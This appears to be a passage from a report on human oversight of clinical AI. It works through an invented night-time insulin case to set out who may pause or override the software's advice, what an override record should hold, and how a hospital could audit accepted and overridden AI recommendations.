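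A pause also needs a time limit. Here the nurse might call the physician twice in the first ten minutes, then call a named deputy. If neither had answered 30 minutes after the pause began, she would call the hospital's emergency team and continue with the protocol. The increase would never take effect because time had run out, as prescriptions did in Shanghai, and the patient would not be left without a plan, as with the warfarin alert in Philadelphia.

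These limits suit this patient because her glucose is 205 and would take hours to become dangerously low. They would be much too long for someone on a vasopressor. A hospital should base each limit on how quickly the patient could come to harm, then check that its staff can meet it.

The deputy should be one person, named on that night's rota, who is allowed to prescribe for the patient. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for describing oversight to a hiring system, they found that two people could both be formally in charge without either taking responsibility. The same could easily happen if the rota listed "the medical team". Their template also separates a person's capability to intervene, which includes authority and skill, from whether an intervention is feasible at the time. The physician on duty has the authority and the skill, but his review isn't feasible while he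 is treating someone else, and a rota that lists only his authority wouldn't show this.

Zhang and colleagues propose that a team review high-risk disagreements. This makes sense for a cancer treatment plan but would be too slow for a decision about a drip at 3 a.m. A team could usefully review that case the next morning.

Software could also start the escalation. In the *CURE-AI* design, the software compares its proposal with the hospital protocol in force. If they differ and the calculated risk exceeds a threshold, it stops automated decisions and sends the conflict to a clinical supervisor. If they differ but the risk does not exceed the threshold, it suppresses its proposal. Either response would keep the increase from reaching the pump, but only if the software had received a signal from the feeding pump or a nurse's entry showing that the interrupted-feed protocol was in force. The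 supervisor would still have to respond.

Whatever the nurse learns during the pause must also reach the software. *Glucose control in intensive care* reports a real case in which it did not. A patient's glucose was 117 mg/dL, and the software advised continuing 6.4 units of insulin an hour and testing again after four hours. The nurse tested after 90 minutes and got 81 mg/dL, but did not enter the result. At the four-hour test, the patient's glucose was 38 mg/dL, which is severe hypoglycaemia. The patient's nutrition had not changed, so the cause was different, but the early result could have prompted a lower dose if it had reached the software or a physician.

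### Who may do what that night

The table shows who has authority in the insulin case. "G" marks a power that the Guangming rules already give. The other entries are proposals for this case, and no hospital has tested them.

| Stage | Accept | Alter | Pause | Override | Suspend | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry: feed status | Nurse | Nurse, after checking the tube | Nurse holds new insulin advice until the entry is right | Not applicable | Site manager, if the feed data are wrong on several wards | Physician on duty |
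| Review: advice to give 4 units an hour | Physician or deputy | Physician or deputy, with a reason | Nurse | Physician (G), including the deputy | Nurse in charge, for the ward | Deputy, after ten minutes without an answer |
| Order: new insulin rate | Physician or deputy signs | Physician or deputy | Nurse, if the order doesn't fit the patient | Physician (G), including the deputy | Nurse in charge, for draft insulin orders | Pharmacist |
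| Execution: the drip | Nurse sets the signed rate | Nurse, within the protocol | Nurse, for up to 30 minutes | Physician (G), including the deputy | Nurse in charge, for software control of pumps | Emergency team, if nobody answers in 30 minutes |
| Monitoring: time of next test | Nurse | Nurse tests sooner | Not applicable | Nurse (G) | Nurse in charge, for suggested test times | Physician, if glucose is below 100 |
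| Oversight: all patients | Safety committee keeps the software in use | Committee changes its settings | Not applicable | Not applicable | Committee, for the hospital | All ward staff and the supplier |

This table keeps Guangming's division of authority because the nurse never overrides the treatment. She can now put treatment on hold, and the deputy takes over the physician's authority without her having to argue about who is in charge. The monitoring row probably needs no new rule, because a suggested time for the next glucose test is much like a reminder to take vital signs, which nurses at Guangming are already allowed to reject. If the software suggested waiting four hours, the nurse could test after 30 minutes on her own authority.

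The nurse in charge would use the power to suspend only if the fault seemed to affect other patients, for example if the software had missed two interrupted feeds in one night.

### The completed record

Zhang and colleagues propose that an override record contain the AI's output, the clinician's detailed reason, the patient's relevant preferences and the final action. The first four rows below follow their proposal, and the remaining rows are this report's own proposals. All entries are invented.

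| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Raise insulin from 3 to 4 units an hour, displayed at 3:00 a.m. |
| Reason | Feeding tube out since about 2:50. Software still listed the feed as running. |
| Patient's preferences | Awake at 3:10. Asked staff not to replace the tube until morning. |
| Final action | Increase refused. Insulin off from 3:02 to 3:18, then 1 unit an hour. Sugar drip from 3:06. |
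| Data behind the output | Glucose 196 at 12:45 and 214 at 2:45, feed running |
| New data | Glucose 205 at 3:02, feed off |
| Software version | Insulin adviser 2.3 |
| Who paused, and under what authority | Night nurse, interrupted-feed protocol |
| Calls | Physician on duty at 3:04 and 3:09, no answer. Deputy at 3:12, answered. |
| Who overrode, and under what authority | Deputy, by phone at 3:18, as covering prescriber. Signed at 3:50. |
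| Follow-up | Glucose 198 at 3:30, then every 30 minutes. Nurse entered all results. |
| Who was told | Physician on duty at 3:40, day team at 7:30, software safety lead at 8:00 |
| Later review | Override right. Feeding pump sent no signal to the software. |

The pause and the override have separate rows, so a reviewer would not mistake the nurse's 16-minute pause for a decision about treatment. The pause could still have been reasonable if the deputy had accepted the increase. The data rows show that the software's advice fitted the readings it had, so the remedy is to connect the feeding pump.

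The patient's preference also affected her treatment. If she had agreed to have a new tube placed right away, the feed might have restarted within an hour or two, and the deputy could have ordered a shorter change to the insulin. A later reviewer who saw only a reason code would not know why she went without food until morning.

A form with 13 fields is too long for a nurse to complete by hand at night. The software can fill in its output, version, data and display time, and the phone system can supply the times of calls. The nurse then records the reason, the patient's wishes and what she did, and the deputy confirms the order. The safety lead adds the review later. Staff would use the full form only for treatments that could cause serious harm, and not, for example, to reject a reminder to turn a patient who has just turned over.

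Documentation may be harder to promote than the override itself. In the evaluation by Alqaisi and colleagues, only 22 of 31 reviewers rated as relevant the component on ethics and accountability, whose bedside advice includes documenting AI-assisted decisions. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing staff in simulations of safe overrides and measuring the quality of their records, although neither measure is validated. A hospital could run this case as a drill at night with a practice patient to check whether the deputy answers the phone.

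### An audit of 400 outputs

The Guangming rules require a log for audit, and the hospital's ethics committee helps with reviews after an adverse event. But these reviews find only the errors that someone noticed. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* points out that nurses' overrides can correct for what an algorithm misses or make care inconsistent, so a hospital needs to check routinely which is happening.

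Suppose a hospital audits 400 treatment recommendations, of which staff accepted 340 and overrode 60. Reviewers apply written criteria, like those in the studies of drug alerts, and judge that 45 of the 60 overrides (75%) were right.

The reviewers then take a random sample of 34 of the 340 accepted recommendations and find 3 that staff should have overridden. If the rest are similar, staff should have overridden about 30 of the 340 (3 ÷ 34 × 340).

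| | Should have been overridden | Should have been accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff overrode | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Staff accepted | About 30 | About 310 | 340 |
| Total | About 75 | About 325 | 400 |

About 75 recommendations needed overriding, and staff overrode 45 of them, or 60%. If the hospital had reviewed only the overrides, it would have found 15 mistaken overrides and might have told staff to override less. Based on the sample, staff wrongly accepted about 30 recommendations, twice as many as they wrongly overrode.

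A sample of 34 is very small, though. With 3 errors found, the 95% confidence interval for errors among all 340 accepted recommendations runs from about 8 to 78. Staff may therefore have caught as many as 85% of the recommendations that needed overriding (45 of 53) or as few as 37% (45 of 123). The hospital could not use these figures to claim that one ward was safer than another or that training had helped since last year.

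If the reviewers checked 170 accepted recommendations and found 15 errors, the estimate would still be 30, but the range for the share of errors caught would narrow considerably, to roughly 50% to 70%. At ten minutes a chart, the review would take about 28 hours, compared with less than six for the smaller sample.

Staff overrode 45 wrong recommendations and 15 right ones, which left 30 fewer wrong decisions than if they had accepted every recommendation. This result does not depend on the sample, but it assumes that what staff did instead was right in the 45 cases and wrong in the 15. It also counts every error equally, although a single wrong insulin dose could do more harm than several unnecessary refusals. The hospital should therefore report high-risk treatments separately, even though smaller groups will make the estimates less certain.

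The audit needs a record of every recommendation, including those that staff accepted. A log of overrides like the one in the Guangming rules would provide the first row of the table but not the second. Where possible, reviewers should judge each recommendation without knowing whether staff accepted it, because they may otherwise defer to a colleague's decision.

The hospital also needs to count pauses separately. Suppose nurses paused 20 treatments during the same period, and in 8 cases the physician on duty did not answer within ten minutes. A deputy might have answered in all 8 cases and prevented any harm, but the hospital would still have learned that its physician on duty was out of reach in 40% of the cases where a nurse needed a decision. It would have to fix that by changing the night rota.
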